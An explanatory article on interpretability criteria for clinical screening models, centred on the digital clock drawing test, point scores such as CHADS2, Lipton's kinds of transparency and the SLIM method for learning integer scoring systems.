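# Interpretability requirements for clinical screening models: simple to compute, easy to understand, easy to check

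## Screening tests, point scores and the clock drawing test

A clinical screening model turns a few facts about a person into a decision about whether to examine them further. Some models are printed cards with points that a doctor adds up at the bedside, while others are computer programs trained on the records of earlier patients. Interpretability requirements limit what a model may contain so that the clinician can work out the result, understand why the model gave it, and check the facts that went into it.

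Older point scores met these requirements more or less by accident, because people wrote them for other people to use. The requirements need to be stated explicitly when a computer can choose among hundreds of measurements. Souillard-Mandar, Davis and colleagues (2015), a group of computer scientists and neuropsychologists, faced this problem while working on the clock drawing test, a common test of thinking in which the patient draws a clock. In *Learning classification models of cognitive conditions from subtle behaviors*, they asked clinicians for guidelines and took three criteria from them: a model should be simple to compute, easy to understand, and built on properties that a clinician can measure quickly and reliably.

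### Screening and diagnosis

*NHS screening explained*, a British government guide for the public, describes screening as a search among people who seem well for those more likely than others to have a disease. It compares screening to a sieve in which most people pass through, and the screening provider offers further tests to those who remain. Diagnosis comes later and determines which disease, if any, a person has.

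The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), in *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (2020), lists the clock drawing test among the brief screening tests for memory and thinking, and stresses that these tests are not meant to diagnose dementia. A positive result should lead to blood tests, brain scans and a full medical and neuropsychological evaluation. The task force uses "screening" only for testing people without recognised symptoms. A doctor who tests a man because his daughter has noticed him forgetting names is following up a symptom, although the doctor may well use the same test.

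An accurate screening tool does not necessarily benefit the people screened. The USPSTF found only one trial, with 4,005 participants, that compared screening for cognitive impairment with no screening, and quality of life did not differ between the two groups over a year. Many participants who screened positive refused follow-up, which limits what the trial can show, and the task force judged the evidence insufficient to weigh benefits against harms.

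### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Suppose ten people take a test that gives each of them a score from 0 to 9, where a higher score means a higher risk of illness. Four of them are ill, and they score 9, 8, 6 and 3. The six healthy people score 7, 5, 4, 2, 1 and 0. No score separates the two groups, so the clinician has to pick a threshold, the score at or above which a person is sent for further examination. Sensitivity is the share of ill people the test flags at that threshold, and specificity is the share of healthy people it does not flag.

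| Threshold | Ill people flagged | Healthy people flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 6 or more | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 3 or more | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Lowering the threshold detects more people who are ill but also flags more who are healthy. The best threshold depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, which cannot be determined from the scores.

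To compare two tests without fixing a threshold, researchers use the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots sensitivity against the share of healthy people flagged at every possible threshold. To draw it for the ten people, we rank them from highest to lowest score and go down the list, moving the line up by a quarter for each of the four ill people and right by a sixth for each of the six healthy people. The AUC is the area under the curve.

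More simply, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen ill person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The example has 4 ill and 6 healthy people, which gives 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one ill and one healthy person. The ill people with scores of 9 and 8 each score higher than all six healthy people, the one with 6 scores higher than five, and the one with 3 scores higher than three. The ill person therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

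The chance that a flagged patient is ill depends on how common the illness is, as well as on the test's sensitivity and specificity. The Mini-Mental State Examination, for example, is an 11-item test scored out of 30, with low scores suggesting impairment. The US Preventive Services Task Force pooled 14 studies with 11,972 people and estimated that, at cut-offs of 23 or 24 points, the test has a sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.90 for dementia. The task force reports that 3.2 per cent of Americans aged 65 to 74 have dementia. If the test performed equally well in a thousand people of that age, it would flag about 28 of the 32 who have dementia and about 97 of the 968 who do not, so fewer than one in four flagged people would have dementia. Among those aged 85 and over, 29.3 per cent have dementia, and with the same accuracy nearly four in five flagged people would have it. A positive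 result is little more than a reason to investigate further, especially in the younger group.

### Points, rules and black boxes

A model's inputs are called features. Each feature is a measured or observed property of a patient or a test, such as age, whether the patient has diabetes, or whether a drawn clock has an hour hand. Types of models differ in how they combine features.

In a scoring system, the user adds and subtracts a few whole-number points. CHADS2, for example, rates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (Ustun and Rudin, 2015) lists one point each for recent heart failure, high blood pressure, an age of 75 or more, and diabetes, and two points for an earlier stroke or "mini-stroke" (a transient ischaemic attack, or TIA). A 78-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation,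 high blood pressure and diabetes who has never had heart failure, a stroke or a TIA scores 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3 out of a possible 6. An earlier TIA would raise her score to 5.

The general form of the score is λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + …, where each x is a feature (here 1 for yes and 0 for no) and each λ is its number of points. Comparing the total with a threshold gives a yes or a no. CHADS2 predicts a future event and does not screen for a present illness, but screening scores have the same form. A panel of physicians agreed on the CHADS2 points by hand, and according to Ustun and Rudin, many medical scores in current use were made this way.

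A rule list is a series of IF-THEN rules in a fixed order. The first rule that applies gives the answer, so no arithmetic is needed. An invented list for the same woman might be: IF she has had a stroke or TIA, THEN high risk; ELSE IF she is 75 or over AND has diabetes, THEN high risk; ELSE IF she has high blood pressure, THEN moderate risk; ELSE low risk. The first rule does not apply to her and the second does, so the clinician stops there without considering her blood pressure, which counted in the point score. Stopping early makes rule lists quick to use. They can also express combinations, such as old age together with diabetes, that a plain sum of points cannot.

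Computer scientists call a model a black box when its calculation is too large or too tangled for a person to follow. One of the black boxes that Souillard-Mandar and colleagues trained on clock drawings was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees into a prediction. Each tree is a branching series of simple questions, and a patient clinician could trace one person's path through it. But this forest had a thousand trees, so nobody could have explained in a sentence why it classified a given patient as impaired, even though every tree was open to inspection.

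### The clock drawing test

In the clock drawing test, the examiner gives the patient a blank sheet and asks for a clock that shows ten past eleven (the command clock). The patient then copies a ready-made drawing of a clock showing the same time (the copy clock). The test takes a couple of minutes and needs only paper and a pen. During the Second World War, researchers used clock drawing to study soldiers with head injuries (Spenciere, Alves and Charchat-Fichman, 2017, *Scoring systems for the Clock Drawing Test*). In 1986 the psychiatrist Kenneth Shulman and colleagues published the first study of it as a screening tool for older patients.

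To draw a clock from memory, a patient has to understand and remember the instruction, know what a clock looks like, space twelve numbers around a circle, and plan the order of the work. Copying a clock depends less on language and memory and more on spatial planning, so a patient who draws a clock badly from memory but copies one well may have more trouble with language or memory than with spatial planning.

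At "ten past eleven" the minute hand belongs on the 2, but patients who cannot resist the literal word "ten" point it at the 10. Souillard-Mandar and colleagues compared people with vascular cognitive disorders (impairment from damaged blood supply to the brain) with healthy people. Almost 80 per cent of those who made this mistake on the command clock were in the impaired group, although that group made up only 23 per cent of the people compared. However, the mistake appeared in only about 4 per cent of the tests, and the researchers found the pattern by searching the same data they used to report it.

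An error on the clock drawing test is not always a sign of illness. *Generational differences in clock drawing test performance* (DeMessie, Tsapatsaris and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 92 adults with no neurological abnormality. Of the 63 aged 18 to 42, 19 made a basic error, such as writing "11:10" or setting the hands to 10 and 11, compared with 2 of the 29 older adults. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for scores on other cognitive tests, and they suspect the cause is that younger people see fewer clocks with hands. The older group is small, but the result suggests that the same feature in a screening model can carry different information in different generations.

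How much a finished drawing reveals also depends on how ill the patient is. In *Qualitative clock-drawing errors across dementia etiologies and mild cognitive impairment*, Banik, Pal and colleagues (2026) collected drawings from 102 patients at a hospital in Kolkata, who were asked to set the hands to ten past ten. No patient with dementia set the hands correctly, and eight of the nine with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia drew no hands. Of the 19 patients with mild cognitive impairment, 13 set the hands correctly and 10 numbered the clock perfectly, although this stage before dementia is when a screening tool would be most welcome. The differences between diagnoses partly reflect severity, since the frontotemporal patients' illness was much more advanced.

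Clinicians score the drawing by hand, and they do not agree on how. Spenciere and colleagues tabulate about 30 scoring systems published over three decades and find no consensus on which is the most accurate. Some systems grade the clock as a whole, others give separate points for the face, the numbers and the hands, and others sort the errors into types. Souillard-Mandar, Davis and colleagues (2016) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning Models for the Digital Clock Drawing Test* that in some systems a feature counts only if the drawing has met all the earlier conditions.

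The same drawing can score very differently depending on the system used. For example, a clock might have a round face, all the numbers in place and two hands of the right lengths, its only fault being that the minute hand points at the 10. On the 20-point scale of Mendez and colleagues, it loses one point and gets 19. It gets 8 out of 10 on Rouleau and colleagues' system, which gives up to 2 points for the face, 4 for the numbers and 4 for the hands. On Shulman's scale, where 1 is perfect and 6 is no recognisable clock, it gets a 3. The Mini-Cog, a very short dementia screen, gives the clock one point only if the numbers and hands are both right, so this drawing gets 0. The cut-offs between normal and impaired also often vary between studies, as the USPSTF found for brief cognitive tests in general. Several of the systems also use loose wording that two clinicians can read differently.

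The advantage of these systems is speed. *Clock‐drawing test*, a study of Chinese-speaking adults in Shijiazhuang, reports that an experienced clinician needs under 10 seconds to score the test on a 3-point scale, under 30 seconds on Rouleau's 10-point scale and under 50 seconds on an 18-point scale.

### The digital pen

In 2006 a group at MIT, Lahey Health and several other American institutions began giving the clock drawing test with a digitising pen. To the patient it seems like a slightly fat ballpoint. It writes in ink on paper and records the position of its tip every 12 milliseconds, to within about a twentieth of a millimetre. Davis, Libon and colleagues (2014), in *THink*, chose a pen over a tablet because they wanted to observe the patient's ordinary, spontaneous behaviour, and some patients worry about tablets.

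The recording is a series of strokes, each stored as a sequence of positions and times. The software must label the strokes before it can measure features such as the hour hand. It first finds the clock circle, usually the longest round stroke, and fits an ellipse to it. It then picks out the likely digits by where and when the patient drew them, because people tend to write the numbers in one go and far from the centre. Each group of strokes goes to a digit recogniser trained on 600 clocks from healthy people. Position helps identify unclear digits, since a scrawl that might be a 3 or a 5 is more likely to be a 5 if it sits between a 4 and a 6. Timing lets the software separate a 12 from a 6 written over it, even when the two are illegible on paper.

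The program recognises more than 96 per cent of the digits on healthy people's clocks. A member of staff corrects the rest by dragging a stroke into the right folder, which takes a minute or two for a fairly normal clock and up to about five minutes for most of the difficult ones.

After that the measuring costs nothing. The 2014 version of the software computed about 500 properties of each test. Many are things a clinician might look for anyway, such as missing digits or the angle by which a hand misses its mark, only more exact. Others have no counterpart on paper:

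- the pause between the last stroke before the hands and the first stroke of a hand
- the share of the time that the patient spends with the pen off the paper, presumably thinking
- stray marks shorter than 0.3 millimetres
- "hooklets", tiny hooks at the end of a stroke that head towards the start of the next one, often less than half a millimetre long and invisible to the eye

Davis and colleagues hypothesize that hooklets show the patient planning ahead, and that gradually losing them might be an early sign of decline. The evidence on pauses is firmer. Patients with mild impairment or early Alzheimer's disease pause longer before drawing the hands, even when the finished clock looks normal.

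Souillard-Mandar and colleagues had first tests from 2,169 people, each of whom drew one clock on command and copied another. They compared 206 people with memory disorders with 406 healthy participants from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running study of a Massachusetts population. People with memory disorders made up 34 per cent of this comparison group. Their share rose to 64 per cent among those who paused for more than 2.3 seconds before drawing the first hand of the copy clock, and to 84 per cent among those who paused that long and also left a hand off the command clock. Anyone can see a missing hand on the paper, but measuring the pause requires the digital pen.

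The group called this comparison screening and distinguished it from a harder, "diagnosis-like" task of telling one group of patients from everybody else in the database, which covered 43 diagnoses. Real screening is somewhat harder than even the easier task, because the people with impairment in the study had already been diagnosed, while a family doctor's waiting room contains many people who are neither clearly ill nor confirmed healthy.

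A computer can use a thousand decision trees to combine a 2.3-second pause, a half-millimetre hook, the width of the digits and several hundred other measurements, but a clinician working from the paper drawing cannot see the hook or time the pause afterwards, and would not have time between patients to add up the rest. A learning method that only maximises accuracy does not take these limits into account, so someone has to decide before training which features a usable model may contain, how many of them, and what the clinician must be able to do with them.

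## From clinicians' guidelines to three criteria

Doctors had standards for judging bedside scores long before computers began to produce such scores. The American physician Alvan Feinstein introduced the word "clinimetrics" in 1982 for the study of the indexes and rating scales that measure symptoms and signs, as Fava et al. (2026) recount in *Measuring clinical findings*. One of Feinstein's examples was the Apgar score, which gives a newborn 0 to 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and colour. In the 1987 book *Clinimetrics*, Feinstein asked whether an index has "sensibility", meaning whether it is sensible for a clinician to use, which depends more on judgement than on statistics.

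*Young Infants Clinical Signs Study 8-sign Algorithm for Identification of Sick Infants*, a review of a checklist for spotting ill babies, lists seven parts of Feinstein's sensibility: purpose and framework, comprehensibility, replicability, a suitable scale, face validity (the index looks reasonable to a clinician), content validity (it covers what matters) and ease of use. The clock drawing criteria include comprehensibility, replicability and ease of use under other names, but not content validity. As a result, the clock researchers' nine-line score for memory impairment breaks none of the three criteria, although it has no line about the clock face, which earns 2 of the 10 points on Rouleau's scale. A clinician might find that omission odd.

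### What doctors already asked of decision rules

In *Clinical prediction rules* (1997), Laupacis, Sekar and Stiell checked how well published rules met such standards. They searched four general medical journals from 1991 to 1994 and found 30 rules, 29 of which they could assess on most points. They judged 28 of the 29 clinically sensible but only 12 (41 per cent) easy to use. Only 17 reports clearly defined the facts that the clinician had to collect, and just one group of researchers had tested whether those facts were reproducible. Two doctors who both found a rule sensible could therefore still record different facts about the same patient.

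The 1997 figures for ease of use are the opinions of people reading journal articles. In *Measuring acceptability of clinical decision rules* (2010), a later group surveyed the intended users. They tested a 12-item questionnaire, the Ottawa Acceptability of Decision Rules Instrument, by mailing it to emergency physicians in Australasia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. The physicians rated two Canadian rules, one for neck injuries and one for head injuries, that help doctors decide whether a patient needs a scan or X-ray.

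As the researchers had predicted, users of a rule rated it higher than non-users, constant users rated it higher than occasional ones, and non-users who might consider the rule rated it higher than those who would not. The questionnaire's items covered 85.5 per cent of the reasons physicians gave for refusing to use the neck rule and 90.2 per cent of those for refusing the head rule.

Respondents rate each of the 12 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), and the score is the average. Seven statements favour the rule and five count against it, according to *Protocol for assessing feasibility, acceptability and fidelity of screening for antenatal depression*, a plan to use the questionnaire to ask 62 midwives in Malawi about a screening procedure. The average shows whether clinicians like a rule and would use it, not whether it is accurate.

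Clinicians also disagree about whether decision rules are too simple or too complicated. *Awareness and use of five imaging decision rules for musculoskeletal injuries*, a systematic review, includes a 2001 survey in which 15 per cent of emergency physicians found decision rules too simplistic, 13 per cent too rigid, 7 per cent time-consuming and 6 per cent difficult. In another study, of rules for neck injuries, 63 per cent gave "too complicated" as a barrier. The percentages are not comparable because the two groups answered different questions about different rules, but simplifying a rule would satisfy some of these doctors and annoy others.

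### The criteria in 2015 and 2016

Souillard-Mandar and colleagues say that what counts as interpretable depends on the field. Their 2015 journal paper and 2016 workshop paper list the three criteria in different orders and with some differences in wording.

| Criterion | Journal paper, 2015 | Workshop paper, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of verification | Listed first. A clinician can measure the feature quickly, if possible by eye, and different clinicians get much the same value. | Listed last. Features that a clinician can easily understand and verify by eye take priority. |
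| Computational simplicity | Listed second. "A number of simple operations"; fewer than 20 features; either a sum of points or an ordered list of IF-THEN rules. | Listed first. "A small number of simple operations"; fewer than 20 features; "a simple form". |
| Understandability | Listed last. The user can see why the model gave its result and can explain it. Among roughly equally useful features, the most understandable one wins. The form of the model matters too. | Listed second. The same, without the remark about form. |

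The largest change concerns verification. In 2015 the criterion was inter-rater agreement, meaning that two clinicians looking at the same drawing should record the same value. The researchers chose their "simplest features" on that basis, so that a doctor with only pen and paper could use the model. The 2016 paper instead uses the word "verify", which suits a clinic where software has already measured the drawing and a person checks the result. It counts a very long or very short total drawing time as easy to verify, although nobody can read that off the finished clock. Its simplest features also have to be "particularly understandable", so one list of features now serves two criteria.

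### A ceiling, a tie-breaker and a priority

The three criteria differ in kind, which affects what happens when they conflict. Computational simplicity is a fixed limit that excludes any model with 20 or more features, however accurate, and anyone can check whether a model complies by counting its features.

Understandability works as a tie-breaker. If A is a model's accuracy and ε is the largest difference that still counts as "roughly equally useful", the rule is to choose the model whose features are easier to understand when A(m₁) and A(m₂) differ by no more than ε. In the 2015 example, if the total drawing time for both clocks gives the most accurate model, but nearly all of its predictive power comes from the command clock, the researchers would give up a little accuracy to use the command clock's time alone. They do not say how much. The size of ε matters because near-ties can add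 up. With ε at 0.01, a modeller could move from an accuracy of 0.84 to 0.83 to 0.82 and call each step a tie. Comparing every candidate with the most accurate model prevents this.

Ease of verification is used to rank the features before anyone has trained a model, so it limits which features the model can use but not how the model combines them. It also depends on clinicians agreeing about a given feature, which an experiment could test.

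Suppose a team has four models for the same screening task, with these invented scores:

| Model | Features | AUC | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 0.86 | includes pen timings |
| B | 12 | 0.84 | uses total time for both clocks |
| C | 12 | 0.83 | uses time for the command clock only |
| D | 12 | 0.78 | every feature visible on paper |

The ceiling rules out A. If a difference of 0.01 counts as a tie, C beats B. The choice between C and D depends on how strongly the team prioritizes visible features. If that priority is absolute, D wins and the team loses 0.05 in AUC. If it is only a preference, the team needs to know how much accuracy to give up for visibility, and the clock papers do not provide a figure. Souillard-Mandar and colleagues avoided the choice by training separate models on the simplest features and on wider sets, though they acknowledged that the wider sets might be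 less practical to use by hand.

### Whose guidelines

Souillard-Mandar and colleagues say little in their papers about where the criteria came from. They do not record how many clinicians they asked, whether they used interviews, questionnaires or conversations, what the clinicians said, or whether any of them disagreed. They give more detail about much smaller matters. For example, when they turned the phrase "slight errors in the placement of the hands" into a computation, they noted that the clinicians on their team had suggested starting thresholds of 15 and 30 degrees.

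Some of the clinicians consulted may well have been co-authors. Three of the 2015 paper's nine authors worked in MIT's computer science laboratory, and several of the other six are neuropsychologists. The clinicians consulted knew the test extremely well, which is a good reason to take their guidelines seriously. But general practitioners also use the clock drawing test, and they may not understand a property that a neuropsychologist grasps at once, such as the delay before the patient draws the first clock hand. Specialists who helped to develop the digital test would also be unlikely to question whether it was worth having.

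Nothing suggests that the guidelines are wrong, and they resemble the standards requested by Feinstein and the 1997 reviewers, who had no experience of the digital pen. The details are more doubtful, such as the limit of 20 features, which Souillard-Mandar and colleagues based on the size of existing manual scoring systems and did not test on anyone.

### Meeting two criteria and failing the third

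A doctor could screen patients with a checklist of 60 possible faults in a clock drawing, each visible at a glance, and refer anyone who has more than 12. The doctor could defend every tick and explain the result simply, by saying that the patient made far more mistakes than healthy people do. The checklist fails only on computational simplicity, because doctors don't have time to go through 60 items per patient. Souillard-Mandar and colleagues describe a similar problem in some published scoring systems, which they call precise but far too laborious for routine use.

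A well-known model for pneumonia fails on understandability. Caruana and colleagues trained it to predict patients' risk of death, as Lipton (2016) describes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk because hospitals had treated them more aggressively and fewer of them had died. A scoring system might reproduce this by subtracting two points for asthma. A doctor could easily do the subtraction and find the asthma in the patient's notes, but could not explain why asthma makes pneumonia less dangerous, because it does not. If hospitals used the score to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would lose the care that had kept them alive. A doctor who insisted on a reason for the subtraction would have a good chance of catching the mistake.

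One of the rules that Souillard-Mandar and colleagues found in the pen recordings is simple to compute and easy to understand, but not easy to check. It predicts memory impairment if the patient spent more than 65 per cent of the test with the pen off the paper. This takes one comparison and has an obvious explanation, that the patient spent most of the time thinking. The rule applied to a fifth of the tests in the memory comparison, and 57 per cent of the people it picked out had a memory disorder, against 34 per cent overall. But a doctor can't check the percentage of time off the paper from the finished drawing, and has to rely on the pen's recording.

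### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Lipton presented *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* at the same 2016 workshop in New York as the second clock paper. Lipton complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the term, and the essay distinguishes several ways the word had been used.

A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training method, for instance whether it provably converges to a single solution. No type of model has these properties automatically. Lipton points out that a very long rule list or a very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

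Computational simplicity is close to simulatability, but with a numerical limit. Lipton also notes that the size of a whole model can differ from the work needed for one case, and a single limit on the number of features hides this difference. A clinician must go through every line of a scoring system for each patient, whereas a rule list of the same size might classify most patients at the second rule. The list is then quick to use even if nobody can hold all of it in mind.

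Decomposability overlaps with understandability, but it applies to each part of a model separately, and a part can mislead when read alone. In Lipton's example, the apparent link between flu risk and vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age or weak immunity. The nine-line clock score has the same problem on a smaller scale. One line subtracts a single point if the two hands are not both present, which makes a missing hand look trivial. But another line awards five points for an hour hand, so leaving out the hour hand lowers the score by six points, while leaving out only the minute hand lowers it by one.

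None of Lipton's criteria corresponds to ease of verification. Decomposability excludes inputs that nobody can interpret, such as anonymous or heavily processed ones. It allows inputs such as the share of time spent thinking, which a clinician can easily interpret but cannot check.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) keeps Lipton's three kinds of transparency but arranges them as nested levels, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The clock criteria do not nest, as the checklist, the asthma line and the thinking-time rule show. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses Lipton's three kinds to sort its candidate models, and it limits the depth of decision trees to keep them simulatable.

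### Explanations added afterwards

All three criteria apply to the model that makes the prediction. A post-hoc explanation is a separate account of a black-box model's result, such as a sentence of text, a picture with the influential areas highlighted, or a list of similar past patients. Lipton sees advantages in this approach, chiefly that the black box keeps its accuracy, and notes that people explain their own decisions in much the same way. However, developers may, deliberately or not, produce explanations that are plausible but wrong.

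Such an explanation can easily mislead a clinician. *Designing Interpretable ML System to Enhance Trust in Healthcare* (Nasarian, Alizadehsani and colleagues, 2023), a systematic review of 74 publications, describes the problem as confirmation bias, in which people tend to assume that the model used the feature they think is important. If a program flags a patient and highlights a missing clock hand, the doctor will probably accept the explanation, whether or not the missing hand had much effect on the result. Cynthia Rudin, who co-wrote both clock papers, has argued on these grounds for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes.

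Lipton also warns that developers who give up accuracy to win doctors' trust with transparent models may hold back better care in the long run. The demand for transparency could, in Lipton's view, be a concession to "institutional biases against new methods". This matters for the clock papers because Souillard-Mandar and colleagues justify interpretability mainly by saying that experts will not accept a model without it. If acceptance were the only reason, it would be better to persuade the doctors and keep the more accurate model. The asthma case gives a stronger reason, since doctors can find errors in an understandable model that accuracy figures on past patients will not reveal.

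### Tests with users

Researchers still have to test whether a model that meets the criteria is easy to use. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three ways of evaluating interpretability. Application-grounded evaluation involves real users doing the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation involves people, often members of the public, doing a simplified task. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a proxy, such as the number of features, instead of people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the type of model is interpretable, and they ask researchers to match their claims to the kind of evidence they have.

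The clock papers rely on proxies for interpretability. Souillard-Mandar and colleagues count features, restrict the form of the model, and select inputs that they believe clinicians will agree on. In 2016 they conclude that their models are as interpretable as the existing manual systems because the new models have about the same size and shape. Clinicians use the manual systems, which gives this conclusion some support, but published rules are often awkward, according to the 1997 review. Nobody in either clock paper timed a doctor using the new score or checked the doctor's arithmetic.

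Such a test would not be hard to design. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest asking people to work out a model's output from its inputs, or to say what would have to change to get a different output. A family doctor could add up the scores for a dozen clock drawings, then say which single correction to each would move the patient across the threshold. An application-grounded version would compare the referrals doctors make with and without the score.

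*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) applied the simplified kind of test to formulas. It measured simulatability as the share of people who correctly answered multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability by asking people how the formula behaves when one variable changes. The researchers then used the answers to build a formula that predicts how interpretable other formulas are. This proxy is based on human performance, but answering survey questions about algebra differs from using a formula as a doctor with a patient.

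User tests can also contradict the assumption that more transparency helps. Nasarian and colleagues cite studies in which too much transparency made it harder for users to notice serious errors, possibly by giving them more information than they could take in. That would support a limit on the number of features. But Doshi-Velez and Kim suspect that experts sometimes prefer a larger model that confirms what they know to a smaller, more opaque one, and the physicians who found decision rules too simplistic would presumably agree.

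### Interpretability as a single number

A formula published in September 2026 takes the proxy approach much further. Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut (2026), in *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data*, rank tabular foundation models, which are large models trained in advance on many tables of data so that a hospital can apply them to its own records. One of their two examples is screening for iron deficiency with routine blood results. They break interpretability into four parts, each scored up to 10:

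- feature importance clarity: whether the model identifies the measurements behind a prediction, and whether they are the ones an expert would expect
- model transparency: how comprehensible the structure is, given the number of parameters and layers and any built-in means of interpretation
- explanation consistency: whether similar patients get similar explanations
- local interpretability: how faithfully post-hoc methods explain the result for one patient

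For iron deficiency screening, the weighted total is 5 × clarity + 4 × transparency + 5 × consistency + 5 × local interpretability, with a maximum of 190.

Explanation consistency is a useful idea that the clock criteria lack. A short rule list can fail it because two patients with almost identical drawings may match different rules, and their doctors will then give them different reasons. However, the fourth part of the formula gives credit for explanations added afterwards, which the clock researchers wanted to make unnecessary. The formula also doesn't measure whether a clinician can check the input values. This may matter less for laboratory blood results than for someone's judgement of a crooked clock hand.

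Unlike the clock criteria, a weighted sum also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, whereas a ceiling on features excludes any model that exceeds it, no matter what else the model does well. Interpretability is one of six areas in the overall ranking, which has a maximum of 1,020 points. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues name it as a top priority for this task, yet SAINT, the only one of the eight ranked models with full marks for interpretability, came sixth.

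Part of the reason is how they assign the marks. They infer the scores from descriptions of each model's design and leave direct measurement to future work. Every part starts at 10 and loses one point if the model lacks explainability tools. Because all four parts depend on that one property, a model can score only 190 or 171 for interpretability. The 19-point gap is less than 2 per cent of the overall maximum, and a model with no explainability tools still receives 90 per cent of the interpretability marks.

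## Computational simplicity: limits on features and operations

Souillard-Mandar and colleagues based their limit of "fewer than 20" features on manual clock scores, which have on average 8 to 15 rules. Each rule uses one or two features, so the total could be anywhere from 8 to 30, and 20 is a round number near the middle. The requirement for a simple form also comes from these scores, since clinicians already scored clocks by adding and subtracting points.

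In their experiments the researchers set tighter limits, allowing a score to use at most 10 of the simplest features or at most 10 of the features that appear in the manual systems. They also used a larger set of 200 features, which a filtering program had chosen for being informative without duplicating one another. The 2015 paper allows 20 of these per score, whereas Souillard-Mandar and colleagues (2016) give 10 as the limit for every score. The two papers report identical accuracy for these models, so one of the limits is probably an error.

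### Learning points from data

A common way to make a points score from data is to fit a statistical model with decimal weights and round them. SAPS II, a score for the risk of death in intensive care, uses model weights multiplied by 10 and rounded to the nearest whole number.

Rounding a model's weights to whole numbers can change its decisions. Suppose a fitted model gives weights of 1.4, 1.4 and 2.6 to three symptoms and flags anyone whose total exceeds 2.7. It flags a patient with the first two symptoms, who scores 2.8, but not a patient with only the third, who scores 2.6. After rounding, the weights are 1, 1 and 3, and the model flags anyone with at least 3 points. The first patient now scores 2 and the second scores 3, so rounding reverses both decisions. A different whole-number score, which gives each symptom one point and flags anyone with at least two, matches the original model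 in every case.

SLIM searches for the whole numbers directly. Ustun and Rudin write the problem as

minimise (1/N) Σ 1[yᵢ(λ·xᵢ) ≤ 0] + C₀‖λ‖₀ + ε‖λ‖₁, with λ in L.

Here N is the number of patients, xᵢ holds the features of patient i, and yᵢ is +1 if that patient is ill and −1 if healthy. λ holds the points and a constant that acts as the threshold. The score classifies a patient as ill if λ·xᵢ is above zero. When the prediction is right, yᵢ and λ·xᵢ have the same sign, so their product is positive. When it is wrong, the product is zero or negative and the bracket equals 1. The first term is the share of patients the score misclassifies, known as the 0-1 loss.

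The second term, ‖λ‖₀, is the number of features with non-zero points, and C₀ is the price of each one. The threshold is free.

The third term adds up the absolute values of the points. It settles ties between scores such as [2, 2, 4] with a threshold of 4 and [1, 1, 2] with a threshold of 2, which have equal first and second terms because they make the same decisions with the same number of features. The absolute values add up to 8 and 4, so SLIM picks [1, 1, 2]. The multiplier ε has to be small enough that this preference never reduces accuracy. With 612 patients, one wrong decision adds 1/612, or about 0.0016, to the loss. Ten features with at most 10 points each add up to at most 100, so any ε below 0.000016 is safe, provided that C₀ is at least 0.0016.

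The set L contains the scores the user will accept. It usually restricts the points to whole numbers from −10 to 10 and can include a hard cap such as ‖λ‖₀ ≤ 10. SLIM may balance the penalties against accuracy, but it searches only within L.

To solve the problem, a computer assigns each patient a variable that must be 1 if the score misclassifies that patient, and each feature a variable α that is 1 if the score uses it. The constraint −10α ≤ λ ≤ 10α forces a feature's points, λ, to be zero when α is 0 and lets them range from −10 to 10 when α is 1. Requiring the α's to add up to 10 or less limits the score to 10 features.

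Nine chosen features with 20 possible non-zero values each give 20⁹, or 512 billion, ways to assign the points. Problems of this type are NP-hard, meaning no known method solves all of them quickly, but good solvers can discard large groups of candidate scores by proving that none of them beats the best one found so far. Ustun and Rudin limited the solver to 10 minutes per model on eight public datasets. On four of them, it proved that every score it returned was the best possible.

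Restricting the candidates also limits overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in the training data. Ustun and Rudin use a bound from learning theory under which, with probability 1 − δ, the true error of every score in L is at most its training error plus √((ln|L| + ln(1/δ)) / 2N), where |L| is the number of scores in L and N is the number of patients in the training data. For nine features picked in advance, whole-number points and a threshold from −10 to 10, 612 patients and δ = 0.05, the extra term is about 0.17. This bound is too loose to be much use on its own, and adding features or widening the range of points loosens it further.

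### The price of a feature

Because the loss is the share of patients classified wrongly, C₀ is the most accuracy that can be lost to remove one feature from a SLIM model. The comparison of 206 people with memory disorders and 406 healthy people has 612 tests. If C₀ is 0.01, each feature adds the same penalty as 6.12 wrong decisions, so SLIM includes it only if it reduces the total number of wrong decisions by at least seven.

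The clock researchers modified this formula by weighting missed cases and false alarms separately and adding a penalty on features that are harder to understand. If a missed case counts twice as much as a false alarm, correcting four missed cases is enough to justify adding a feature (8/612 = 0.013), but correcting six false alarms is not (6/612 = 0.0098).

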